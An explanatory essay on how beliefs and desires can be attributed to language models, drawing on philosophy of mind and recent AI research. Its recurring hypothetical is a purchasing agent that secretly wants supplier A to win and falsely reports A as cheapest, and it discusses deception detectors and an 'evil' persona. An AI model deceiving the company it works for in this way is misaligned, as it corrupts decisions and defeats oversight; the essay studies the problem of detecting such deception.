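# Inferring what AI systems believe and want from their answers, their behaviour and their internal states

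## What it means to say that a language model believes or wants something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation, and AI agents are language models with access to tools, such as a web browser or a company's ordering system. People who use these systems, and many who study them, describe them in psychological terms, saying that a model thinks the file is in another folder, knows the capital of France, or wants to be helpful. Philosophy is as relevant as computer science to whether such descriptions are ever true and how anyone could find out.

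A company uses a language model to choose its suppliers. The model reads the quotations, recommends supplier A and says that A is the cheapest. It could give this same answer in three different cases. It may believe that A is the cheapest and want to save the company money. It may believe that supplier B is cheaper but want A to win the contract. Or it may have no stable belief about the prices, and would have named B if the quotations had been in a different order.

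The company has good reason to care which case it is in. Lying is, roughly, asserting something one believes to be false so that the hearer will accept it. Deception is broader and covers any intentional causing of a false belief, while scheming, in AI safety, means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Evaluators who measure deception therefore assume that the system has beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The agent is honest if it believes A is the cheapest, even if it has misread a quotation, but it is lying if it believes B is cheaper. If it has no stable belief, it is doing neither, though the company still shouldn't trust it with the budget.

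### From text to activations to an answer

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the standard account of how a language model works. The model is an artificial neural network, made of many layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every user of the model.

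To process a sentence, the program first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through the layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the vector for "it" to take up information from "class". The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the input.

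From the final vector the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "To be or not to", for example, a language model assigns a high probability to the token "be". The program running the model usually samples: it draws one token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. A stated answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers, and the same question can get a different answer on the next run.

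Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, often trillions of words. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers then train it further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as example conversations and answers that people have ranked. This second stage, called fine-tuning, changes the network's weights, whereas an instruction in the prompt changes only its activations.

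Fine-tuning also gives a chatbot its usual character. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) defines *personas* as the characters a model adopts through its training or its context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one, the helpful Assistant. The company that runs the purchasing agent can also specify a persona by describing one in the instructions that precede the conversation.

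Critics who say that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts tokens need a further argument. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, and it leaves out the training that comes after pretraining. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, adds that belief and desire are fairly "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether they apply depends little on how a system works inside. Neither reply establishes that any model has beliefs.

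### Beliefs, desires and their numerical forms

Philosophers call belief, desire, hope, fear and intention propositional attitudes because each is a state directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of Galileo, who believes that the earth moves. The content of his belief is the proposition *that the earth moves*. Different attitudes can have the same content, since a person may believe that A will win the contract, or want it, or dread it. Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it does not, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

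Knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough to tell what it believes or wants. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even when the full proposition is known, we still need to know whether the system believes it or wants it to be true, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

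Belief and desire can both be represented by numbers. Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Utility represents strength of desire, so the outcomes an agent prefers have higher utility for that agent. Utility has no obvious absolute scale, so only comparisons between outcomes mean much.

Decision theory combines the two numbers. An ideally rational agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence in that outcome, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that choosing A over B saves €100 if A is cheaper and wastes €300 if B is. For an agent that cares only about money and has credence *p* that A is cheaper, the expected gain from choosing A is

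100*p* − 300(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.75. Now give the agent a wish for A to win that is worth €200 to it. The threshold falls to 0.25, and the agent will recommend A even while thinking that B is probably cheaper. A choice reflects credence and utility together, which is one part of the intentional circle, the difficulty of establishing a belief, a desire or a meaning without relying on another of the three.

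Attitudes can also be active or dormant. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This belief is dispositional, and becomes occurrent when the person wakes up and uses it to answer a quiz question. Chalmers locates occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. If fine-tuning has given the purchasing agent a lasting preference for A, that preference is stored in the weights even when there is nothing to buy. A judgement that A's quotation is the lowest can exist only in activations, because the quotation arrived after training ended. This division is rough, however. During a conversation, the program stores some activations from earlier tokens and uses them later, so the agent can retain a price for an hour without any change to its weights.

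### Three kinds of evidence

An investigator who wants to know what the purchasing agent believes can ask it, but the value of its stated answer depends on whether the agent has a belief to report and reports it faithfully. The investigator can also look at other behaviour, such as whether the agent still chooses A when someone swaps the names on the two quotations. A third option is to study the model's internal states. A researcher can train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations, or carry out an intervention, which means changing the activations or weights and observing the effect.

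A stated answer is also behaviour, but it deserves separate treatment because it has content of its own. The sentence "A is the cheapest" is about prices, whereas an order sent to A is not about anything until someone interprets it.

How much each kind of evidence matters depends on what a belief is. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough, so behaviour could in principle be sufficient evidence. Representationalism also requires an internal state with the right content and causal role. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations but consider it debatable whether these amount to beliefs. One reason for doubt is that a model's outputs can change from prompt to prompt.

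### Quasi-belief

Much of the discussion gets stuck on whether a computer program can *really* believe anything. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this question by introducing the term "quasi-belief". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition, which is that a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that *p*, under a suitable scheme of interpretation. Quasi-desire works in the same way. An interpretationist would accept this as a definition of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term. Whether the system also has a genuine belief is left open, so saying that the purchasing agent quasi-believes A to be cheapest doesn't imply that its belief is fake.

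Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. His paper on interpretability also allows for "generalized" propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Congdon objects that the standard for quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires is too low, since ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could then be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. That is true, but it matters little in a case like the purchasing agent's, where the dispute is over *which* quasi-belief the agent has.

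Congdon also objects, more persuasively, that if a single instruction to play a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs, the term "quasi-belief" may describe only a prediction that fits the context, not a lasting psychological state. Chalmers thinks that a core of consistency is enough for us to interpret a model as having quasi-beliefs, and that current models have such a core. Whether a given agent has one on a given subject, such as the price of printer paper, still has to be tested.

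Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges caution with the word "belief" because language models work so differently from people. On this view, less caution is needed as developers add capabilities, especially ones that let a system find things out by interacting with the world. For example, the word fits a purchasing agent that can look up a price and correct itself better than it fits a program that only continues text.

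### Which thing holds the belief

If there is a belief about supplier A, something has to hold it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several candidates. One is the model itself, the abstract function that its architecture and weights specify. Chalmers rejects this candidate because the model does not change during a conversation and because its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a service may process one message in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

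A more promising candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a chain of instances in which each takes over the conversation history from the one before.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model's stored activations from earlier tokens also connect the steps. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers, which is far more than a transcript holds. A different model cannot read this store and has to build its own from the text,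 so Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character a user talks to emerges from the exchange between user and model, so it can survive a change of machinery. They also argue that the character plausibly has mental states if attributing them is the efficient way to predict the conversation.

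Personas complicate this, because one conversation can contain more than one. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted away from its Assistant persona. They edited the stored activations of its earlier replies, moving them about 15% along the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model answered "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and "language model" every time with it. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a persona has a basis in the activations as well as in the words. Beckmann and Butlin also cite work by Gilg and colleagues on an internal direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the task of writing a phishing email, activation along this direction is weak when the model is the Assistant and strong when it has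 taken on an "evil" persona, so whatever the direction measures appears to belong to the persona.

Beliefs can also change within a single persona. Smolin and Wilder let models reason about a problem, split the conversation into separate branches and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. The beliefs had changed meaningfully as the models reasoned, so an instance that has thought about a problem may hold a view that a fresh copy of the same model does not.

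Whether the purchasing agent's preference for supplier A belongs to the conversation, the model or a persona has practical consequences. If someone has slipped a line into the agent's instructions telling it to favour A, the preference belongs to that conversation and ends with it. If fine-tuning produced the preference, it may appear in every conversation the model has, and it makes more sense to attribute it to the model. If the preference appears only when the agent plays a ruthless negotiator, it belongs to that persona. An auditor who opens a new conversation and asks the model what it thinks of supplier A could therefore get a sincere answer that doesn't reflect the preference of the original conversation or persona.

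## The intentional circle: why belief, desire and meaning are defined through one another

An answer is sincere if it matches what the speaker believes, so an auditor who calls a model's answer sincere has already assumed something about the model's beliefs. Philosophers faced this problem decades before language models existed, when they tried to define belief without using any other mental term.

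### Brentano's thesis

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano proposed that every mental phenomenon has an object, and that this distinguishes the mental from the physical. Someone who judges affirms or denies something, and someone who desires has a desire for something. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, though it is not limited to intentions. A belief about paper has it, and so does a dislike of paper or a plan to buy some.

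The object of a mental state need not exist. A reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who never existed, but Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality*). This puzzled Brentano, because a relation normally needs two things, and in 1911 he suggested that mental reference might better be called "quasi-relational". Later philosophers gave the name "Brentano's thesis" to his claim that all mental phenomena have intentionality and nothing physical does.

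Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), restated the thesis as a claim about sentences and gave three marks of an intentional sentence. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" is intentional because neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there are any honest men, whereas "Diogenes sits in his tub" implies that there is a tub. "James believes there are tigers in India" is intentional because neither it nor its denial implies anything about where tigers live. The third mark is that replacing a name with another name or description of the same thing can make a true sentence false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, even though that man was Eisenhower.

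Chisholm's version of the thesis is that we can describe everything physical without intentional sentences, but to describe believing or wanting we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we need for nothing else. Because of the clause about special terms, inventing a word to avoid an intentional sentence doesn't refute the thesis. For example, we could replace "he takes it to be a deer" with "his perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but we don't need the word "deer-inclusive" to describe anything physical.

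We might also say that a cash register "knows that 7 and 5 are 12". Chisholm was happy to replace this with a description of which slip comes out when someone presses which keys. People who regard a language model's beliefs as a figure of speech are in effect comparing the model to a cash register. One difficulty with this comparison is that the full description of the model's calculation consists of billions of multiplications and contains no terms for suppliers or prices. We can use it to predict the output, but it doesn't give us a replacement for the sentence "the agent believes that A is the cheapest".

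Niel's *From Mental Phenomena to Propositional Attitudes* argues that the move from minds to sentences breaks with Brentano, who was describing mental life and not the logic of language. The marks also pick out some sentences that have nothing to do with minds. Patrick Suppes's *Behaviorism* (1969) gives an example from arithmetic. Astronomers at the time counted nine planets, and it is necessary that nine is greater than seven, but it is not necessary that the number of planets is greater than seven. The marks are therefore a rough guide to the mental at best. Chisholm's arguments about defining belief can survive this objection, since they depend on what happens when someone tries to define it.

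### Three attempts to define belief

One attempt defines belief through words. A. J. Ayer suggested that a man believes there are unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences with words that refer to unicorns. This definition would suit a language model, since it does little except produce sentences. But "refers to" is an intentional term, because the German word *Einhorn* refers to unicorns whether or not any exist. Anyone who defines belief through reference therefore has to define reference without mentioning belief.

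Rudolf Carnap had a definition that seemed to do this. It concerned the "intension" of a predicate, roughly its meaning:

The intension of "Q" for a speaker is the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply "Q" to it.

On Chisholm's reading, a speaker ascribes "Q" to an object by answering yes to the question "Q?" in its presence. He then imagined Karl, a German speaker who mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when someone asks "Hund?" By Carnap's definition, the fox fulfils the condition for *Hund*, so Karl's word no longer means "dog".

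Karl is usually right about dogs, so we could count only the condition that objects fulfil more often than not when he says yes. This fails if he has never met another fox. He has then never said yes to "Fuchs?" in front of a fox, so the new definition wrongly implies that the fox does not fall under his word for foxes. We can fix this by defining the intension as the condition Karl must *believe* an object to fulfil before he will apply the word, but then we can no longer use meaning to define belief. Carnap later conceded that a definition of "designates" should use "believes". Someone who hears a language model call a fox a dog faces the same problem, because a wrong belief about the animal and an unusual meaning for the word would explain the answer equally well.

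Another attempt uses signs. Chisholm had asked in his earlier paper, *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, whether a theory of signs could refute Brentano. Once a dog has learned that a bell precedes food, the bell is a sign of food to the dog. We can't define a sign as something that makes the dog *expect* food, because expecting is intentional. Psychologists tried instead to define a sign as a substitute stimulus, which affects the animal similarly to the thing it stands for.

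It is hard to say how similar the effects of two stimuli must be for one to be a sign of the other. If one shared effect is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since all of them cause some neural activity. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog also eats it. If the bell must have effects that only food can have, then only food can be a sign of food.

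Hans Reichenbach's version has the same problem. He proposed that a person takes something to be a dog when the person is in a bodily state that always occurs when a dog stimulates the senses. Being alive is such a state, so every living person would be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach tightened the definition to include all the neural properties that such stimulation requires, but then nobody could ever look at a dog and take it for a fox. Chisholm objects that these definitions give wrong results. Trying to fix them by speaking of responses "appropriate to" dogs brings back an intentional term, because the phrase already connects the response to what it is about.

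Suppes thought that Chisholm had offered too few options and had forgotten that the dog has to learn. His own definition uses the probability that the dog salivates:

- before training, it is about 1 when there is food
- before training, it is about 0 when the bell rings without food
- during training, bell and food come together, and it is about 1
- after training, it is about 1 when the bell rings without food

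None of these conditions mentions belief or expectation. The definition allows for misleading signs, because the bell can ring when no food is coming. It also deals with the problem of similarity, because the experimenter picks one response and ignores the others, just as a physicist studying a magnet ignores its shadow.

This is a good reply about signs, but it doesn't extend to belief. The dog in the experiment is hungry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism notes that experimenters likewise keep rats below their normal weight so that they can assume the rats want the food. Experimenters can at least measure weight without referring to desire. With human subjects, they assume that people understand the instructions and want to cooperate, and no similar physical measurement can confirm this. A language model taking a written test is more like the human subject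 than the rat.

Chisholm thought the most promising attempt was to start with expectation, which he considered one of the simplest intentional states. The proposal is:

"S expects E" means that S is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if E occurred, or disrupted if and only if E did not occur.

"Fulfilled" might then mean reinforced, in the psychologist's sense, and "disrupted" might mean surprised or shocked. Chisholm accepted that these definitions could work for the dog and the bell. He then applied them to Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes.

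The fulfilment doesn't occur if Jones meets his aunt but takes her for someone else, and it does occur if he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt. We therefore have to add that Jones must *take* the person to be his aunt, which is an intentional term. If he believes the railway station is the bus terminal, meeting his aunt there may surprise him, so we also have to add something about where he *believes* he is. If he pays only a short visit and doesn't care much about his aunt, her absence won't disturb him. We could add that he *looks for* her, but he still won't mind her absence if he has more pressing desires that he can satisfy at the station. The definition of one simple expectation now includes perception, belief, searching and desire.

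A language model's probability for the next token is an expectation about text. It may make the model look like an easier case than Jones, because researchers can read the number directly and a low probability for the token that actually comes is a sort of surprise. But a model that gives a high probability to "A" after "the cheapest supplier is" may only be predicting what the document's writer would put.

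Chisholm concluded that Brentano's thesis has some justification until someone produces a nonintentional definition, but he did not prove that such a definition is impossible. He does not use the phrase "intentional circle" in this chapter. It appears, in quotation marks, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, as something that some philosophers of meaning hope to break out of.

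### Quine and Brentano draw opposite lessons

W. V. Quine, though a committed behaviourist, accepted that intentional terms cannot be defined in non-intentional ones. According to Simpson's *Brentano y Quine*, he thought this meant either that intentional terms are indispensable and deserve a science of their own, as Brentano held, or that they have no basis and a science of them would be empty. Quine took the second view.

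Quine's reason was a thesis about translation. A linguist who meets an unknown language can observe when people utter a word and what they agree to, but Quine argued that such facts never settle a single correct translation. If we could use the word "believe", we could settle it easily, because a word means "rabbit" if the speaker is disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits. Someone confident about belief would therefore conclude that translation is determinate, but Quine was confident that it is not, so he concluded that belief has no place in an account of what reality is ultimately like. He still used the word in daily life because he found the notion obscure but useful.

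Belief is not baseless merely because we cannot define it in other terms. To conclude that it is, Quine also needed the premise that an account of behaviour and physical constitution leaves nothing out. He held that premise because he thought he could explain language without any mental notions. Few psychologists today would accept this. Suppes rejected the demand for definitions altogether. He pointed out that the founders of modern mechanics never defined Aristotle's "natural" and "violent" motion in their own terms, and that mechanics did very well without such definitions.

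Following Brentano, Chisholm argued in a later paper, *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), that thought explains language. For example, the German word *Pferd* refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. He avoided the circle by leaving three intentional notions undefined (attributing, considering and endeavouring) and using them to define meaning. He admitted that most philosophers of language started with words instead, and that the only way to decide between the two approaches was to see which gives the simpler system.

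The choice is more pressing for language models. Chisholm's order fits a child who wants milk before knowing the word for it, but a language model begins with a huge body of other people's sentences. *Three Views of Language* defends the rival order, in which the meanings of words in a public language help to constitute what people believe, but acknowledges that this view risks circularity once someone asks what gives the public words their meanings.

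### The circles of definition, evidence and validation

Chisholm found this circle of definition, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a clear modern example from Robert Stalnaker. On his account, people desire something if the actions they are inclined to take would probably bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if those actions would probably get them what they desire if it and their other beliefs were true. Each definition uses the other term, and this seems hard to avoid. In *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, Bealer observes that going without food might make people want food if they believe that eating will relieve hunger, but not if they believe that it will cause painful cramps.

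Even with perfect definitions, investigators would face a circle of evidence. To infer a belief from an action or an answer, they have to make assumptions about desires and meanings, and the evidence for those assumptions is more behaviour of the same kind.

The circle of validation arises when someone tests an instrument for detecting a mental state. For example, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that testing a lie detector for AI systems requires examples of lies, and that labelling them requires knowing what the system believed. For a related reason, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that look inside a model need to be grounded in its behaviour.

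Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the others. Chemists can define water as H₂O without circularity, but they still need a test to find out what is in a particular glass. Doctors could recognise many cases of polio by their symptoms before anyone knew of the virus that defines the disease. A company that wants to know what its purchasing agent believes may therefore be able to accept a circular definition of belief more easily than circular evidence for it.

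### The circle of evidence, premise by premise

Suppose the purchasing agent says "A is the cheapest". The argument that this cannot establish what it believes goes as follows:

1. The answer reveals a belief only if it means what it seems to mean and is sincere.
2. What the answer means depends on further beliefs and desires.
3. Whether the answer is sincere depends on further beliefs and desires.
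4. The answer does not establish those further beliefs and desires.
5. So the answer alone cannot establish the belief.

Premise 1 is too strong. Someone who knows a speaker's habits can learn a great deal from an insincere answer. If an agent always names the wrong supplier when a competitor asks, its answer to a competitor is good evidence of what it thinks, just as a clock that is always an hour slow is good evidence of the time. The premise is true if we limit it to cases where people take the agent at its word, as they usually do.

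Premise 2 is weaker for a language model than for Karl. Chisholm argued that words have meanings only because people use them to express thoughts, but those people need not include the speaker. "Cheapest" gets its meaning from how millions of English speakers use it, and a model trained on their sentences can use the word with that meaning, just as "hello" is still an English word when a parrot says it. The speaker may still mean something different by the word. For example, the agent could be comparing prices per sheet while the company means the price of the whole order, including delivery. Follow-up questions can often clear this up. Someone has to interpret the answers to those too, but if the agent keeps using a word in the normal way across hundreds of varied questions, a private meaning becomes an unlikely explanation.

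Premise 3 is the most secure, because sincerity is defined through the belief we are trying to find. The company could check the agent's record on purchases where the company knew the prices. Ninety-nine right answers out of a hundred would show that the agent is accurate, but they would show that it is sincere only if we assume that it also believed the truth on those occasions. An agent with a secret preference for supplier A could still answer correctly about every purchase that A did not bid for. Role play makes sincerity even harder to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, and an actor's lines are neither sincere nor lies.

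Premise 4 is true, but the conclusion that follows is modest. An answer that cannot *establish* a belief may still be evidence for it, as a little arithmetic shows. Before asking, the company gives a probability to each of the three cases it has to tell apart. The honest agent and the agent that secretly wants A to win will both name A, while an agent with no stable belief will do so half the time. These figures are invented for illustration:

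| Case | Probability before the answer | Chance of naming A | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes A is cheapest, honest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Believes B is cheaper, wants A to win | 0.1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| No stable belief | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column is the product of the two numbers before it, divided by the sum of those products over all three cases, which is 0.8. The answer has made it more likely that the agent believes A is cheapest. But honesty was five times as likely as lying before the answer and is still five times as likely after it. Repeating the question would eventually rule out the agent that answers at random, but it would never change the ratio between the honest agent and the determined liar. To change that ratio, the company needs evidence that is more likely if the agent is honest than if it is lying, or the reverse.

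### Defining the terms together

A circular set of definitions can still be useful. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4 each describe *x* in terms of *y*, and together they determine that *x* is 7 and *y* is 3. David Lewis applied a similar idea to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), using a technique from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

The encyclopedia's entry on functionalism illustrates it with a toy theory of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, and anxiety. It also tends to produce wincing or moaning. We join these statements into one, replace every mental term with a variable, and say that there are states that fit:

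∃x∃y∃z∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Pain is whatever takes the place of *x*, the belief is whatever takes the place of *y*, and so on. The sentence mentions only injuries, movements, causes and unnamed states, so it contains no mental terms. Lewis had already described the general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, where he remarked that to define theoretical terms is to show how to do without them.

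Defining all mental states together solves the problem with the definition of Jones's expectation. Each qualification about what Jones takes, believes or looks for still brings in another mental state, but this is harmless if that state is defined at the same time. This advantage is not unique to functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is its causes and effects. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the same method if they allow references to the causes that underlie dispositions to behave.

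However, the method needs a good theory to start from, because a loose one fits too many things. Ned Block worried that the economy of Bolivia might satisfy a theory made only of common-sense remarks about the mind. Suppose our theory of the purchasing agent is that a low quotation from A tends to cause one state, an instruction to save money tends to cause another, and the two together tend to cause an order to A. A spreadsheet with a price comparison in one cell and a "minimise cost" setting in another would also satisfy it. We can add generalisations until the spreadsheet no longer fits, but Lewis's method can't establish which of them are true of a language model. We still have to find out which states, if any, play these roles in a given system, and that returns us to the circle of evidence.

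### Holistic evidence

Other sciences can't test hypotheses one at a time either. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with many background assumptions. The encyclopedia's entry on the analytic/synthetic distinction gives the example of a thermometer, which indicates the temperature only if it is made of the right materials and properly calibrated, nothing else is disturbing it, and the physics behind its design is roughly correct. Nobody concludes from this that temperature is unknowable. Quine extended this view, often called confirmation holism, to everything we believe, including mathematics. His dismissal of belief and desire is therefore slightly odd.

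On this view, the circle of evidence is ordinary science. An investigator proposes a set of beliefs, desires and meanings together and keeps the set that best explains the evidence. Lewis proposed doing this for a man called Karl in *Radical Interpretation*.

The comparison is fair up to a point. We can check a thermometer against melting ice, or against a second thermometer that works on a different principle, without assuming that the first one is accurate. It is harder to find a similar independent check for beliefs. Suppes cites studies of betting, in the laboratory and at the racetrack, in which most people tended to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. He presents this as a finding about belief that does not depend on any intentional notions. But a bettor who enjoys backing long shots would bet on the same horses while judging the odds correctly. We therefore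 have to assume something about what bettors want before we can infer their beliefs from their bets.

The same goes for the purchasing agent, although an investigator has more control over it than over a gambler. The investigator can change one price, remove any mention of a reward or run the same purchase a thousand times. These tests make some combinations of belief and desire much harder to defend than others, though they don't give direct access to a belief. Holism is a good answer to the claim that interdependent evidence is worthless, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much weight to give a particular piece of evidence. According to the encyclopedia, Quine never explained how holistic confirmation is supposed to work.

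### Meaning from causes and functions

A more ambitious reply tries to define representation without using words about meaning or the mind, which Chisholm thought nobody had done. Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) states the requirement as a condition C, containing no such words, such that R represents S if and only if C holds. With such a condition, we could in principle work out the content of an internal state from physical facts alone, without first interpreting anything the system says.

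Resemblance can't explain representation because it runs in both directions. If a portrait resembles Mao, then Mao resembles the portrait, but he doesn't represent it. Defining representation as being able to learn about one thing from another has the same problem, since we can learn about the weather from a barometer and about the barometer from the weather. Causes look more promising because they run in one direction and involve particular things. Fred Dretske based his theory on information, which he understood as a lawful correlation in which R carries information about S to the extent that S is reliably responsible for R. For R to count as a representation, people usually also require that the system use it as information about S.

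The standard difficulty for causal theories of representation is misrepresentation. If R represents S because S caused R, then S must have occurred, and R is true. So the theory cannot explain how a false belief can be about anything. Yet people often have false beliefs, and a purchasing agent can be wrong about prices.

Dretske's solution was to separate learning from later use. During learning, a teacher makes sure that the internal state occurs only when S is really there, and this fixes what the state represents. If something else triggers the state afterwards, it represents falsely. Fodor argued that this does not work, and the agent illustrates a problem. Suppose that during training a certain pattern of activations occurs whenever A has the lowest price. Later A sends a quotation with a misplaced decimal point, and the pattern occurs although A is expensive. Dretske would call this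 an error. But the misprinted quotation would have produced the same pattern during training, so one could equally say that the pattern always represented *A's quotation shows the lowest figure*, in which case the agent has made no mistake.

Fodor later proposed that errors depend on correct uses, but correct uses do not depend on errors. Cows seen in poor light sometimes make people think "horse", but only because horses make people think "horse". Horses would still have this effect if no one ever mistook a cow for one. This test can give the wrong answer about the purchasing agent, which learns about prices only through the figures on the quotations. If the figures stopped producing the pattern, the real prices would stop producing it too, but the figures could still produce it if they were no longer connected to the real prices. Fodor's test therefore implies that the pattern represents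 the figures, so the misprint is once again not an error.

Ruth Millikan (2021), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, explains representation by purpose instead of present causes. She thinks Brentano was wrong that only minds can be related to something that does not exist, because a natural purpose can also go unfulfilled. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which it got from natural selection. If an internal state has the function of matching some fact, it can misrepresent that fact by failing to match it, and we can explain this without mentioning belief. For a language model, the natural counterpart of selection is training, which preserves whatever helped the network predict text or give answers that people approved of.

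That history may not be specific enough. A pattern that helped during training could have the function of tracking which supplier is cheapest, which one the documents describe as cheapest, or which answer a human rater would accept. If the three always coincided in training, all of them fit the record equally well. Frances Egan made the general point, in a comment on the philosophy blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that neither informational theories nor those based on function pick out contents as fine-grained and determinate as we assume mental representations have. The differences would matter to the company, because an agent that tracks the real price will look for a second source when a quotation seems odd, and one that tracks the rater's approval may not.

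## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

When a quotation seems odd, the company can watch whether its purchasing agent looks for a second source. If it does, the company has some reason to think the agent cares about real prices, without having to work out what any pattern of activations represents. We judge what dogs, colleagues and chess opponents believe and want in much the same way, usually without knowing anything about their brains. It is easy to overlook how much these judgements depend on assumptions.

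### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three ways to predict it, which he called stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for it to be practical, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in. Predictions from the design stance rely on what the parts are for. Someone can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin by assuming that each part does its job, without knowing which metal the bell contains. A chess player taking the intentional stance ascribes goals and information to the computer, assumes that it is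 rational, and works out what it ought to do. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's best hope was to look for the best move and expect the computer to make it. An employee also takes the intentional stance when expecting the purchasing agent to order from the cheapest supplier.

Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour someone can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought it misguided to ask whether a computer *really* has beliefs, because the predictions are the same if we call the beliefs an information store. Chalmers introduced quasi-belief for a similar reason. The system must be able to use the information, however. Dennett's example is a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He has the information in it, but not in a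 sense that would help anyone predict what he will do.

Intentional predictions can fail even when the machine works as its designers intended. The player may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, or may be worse at chess than the computer and miss the best move. The intentional stance also can't predict the computer's lapses, because it assumes that the design is as good as possible. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first suppose they didn't hear something or wanted something else, and question their rationality only later. This usually works well, but it also lets us defend almost any view of an agent by changing what we think it knew or wanted.

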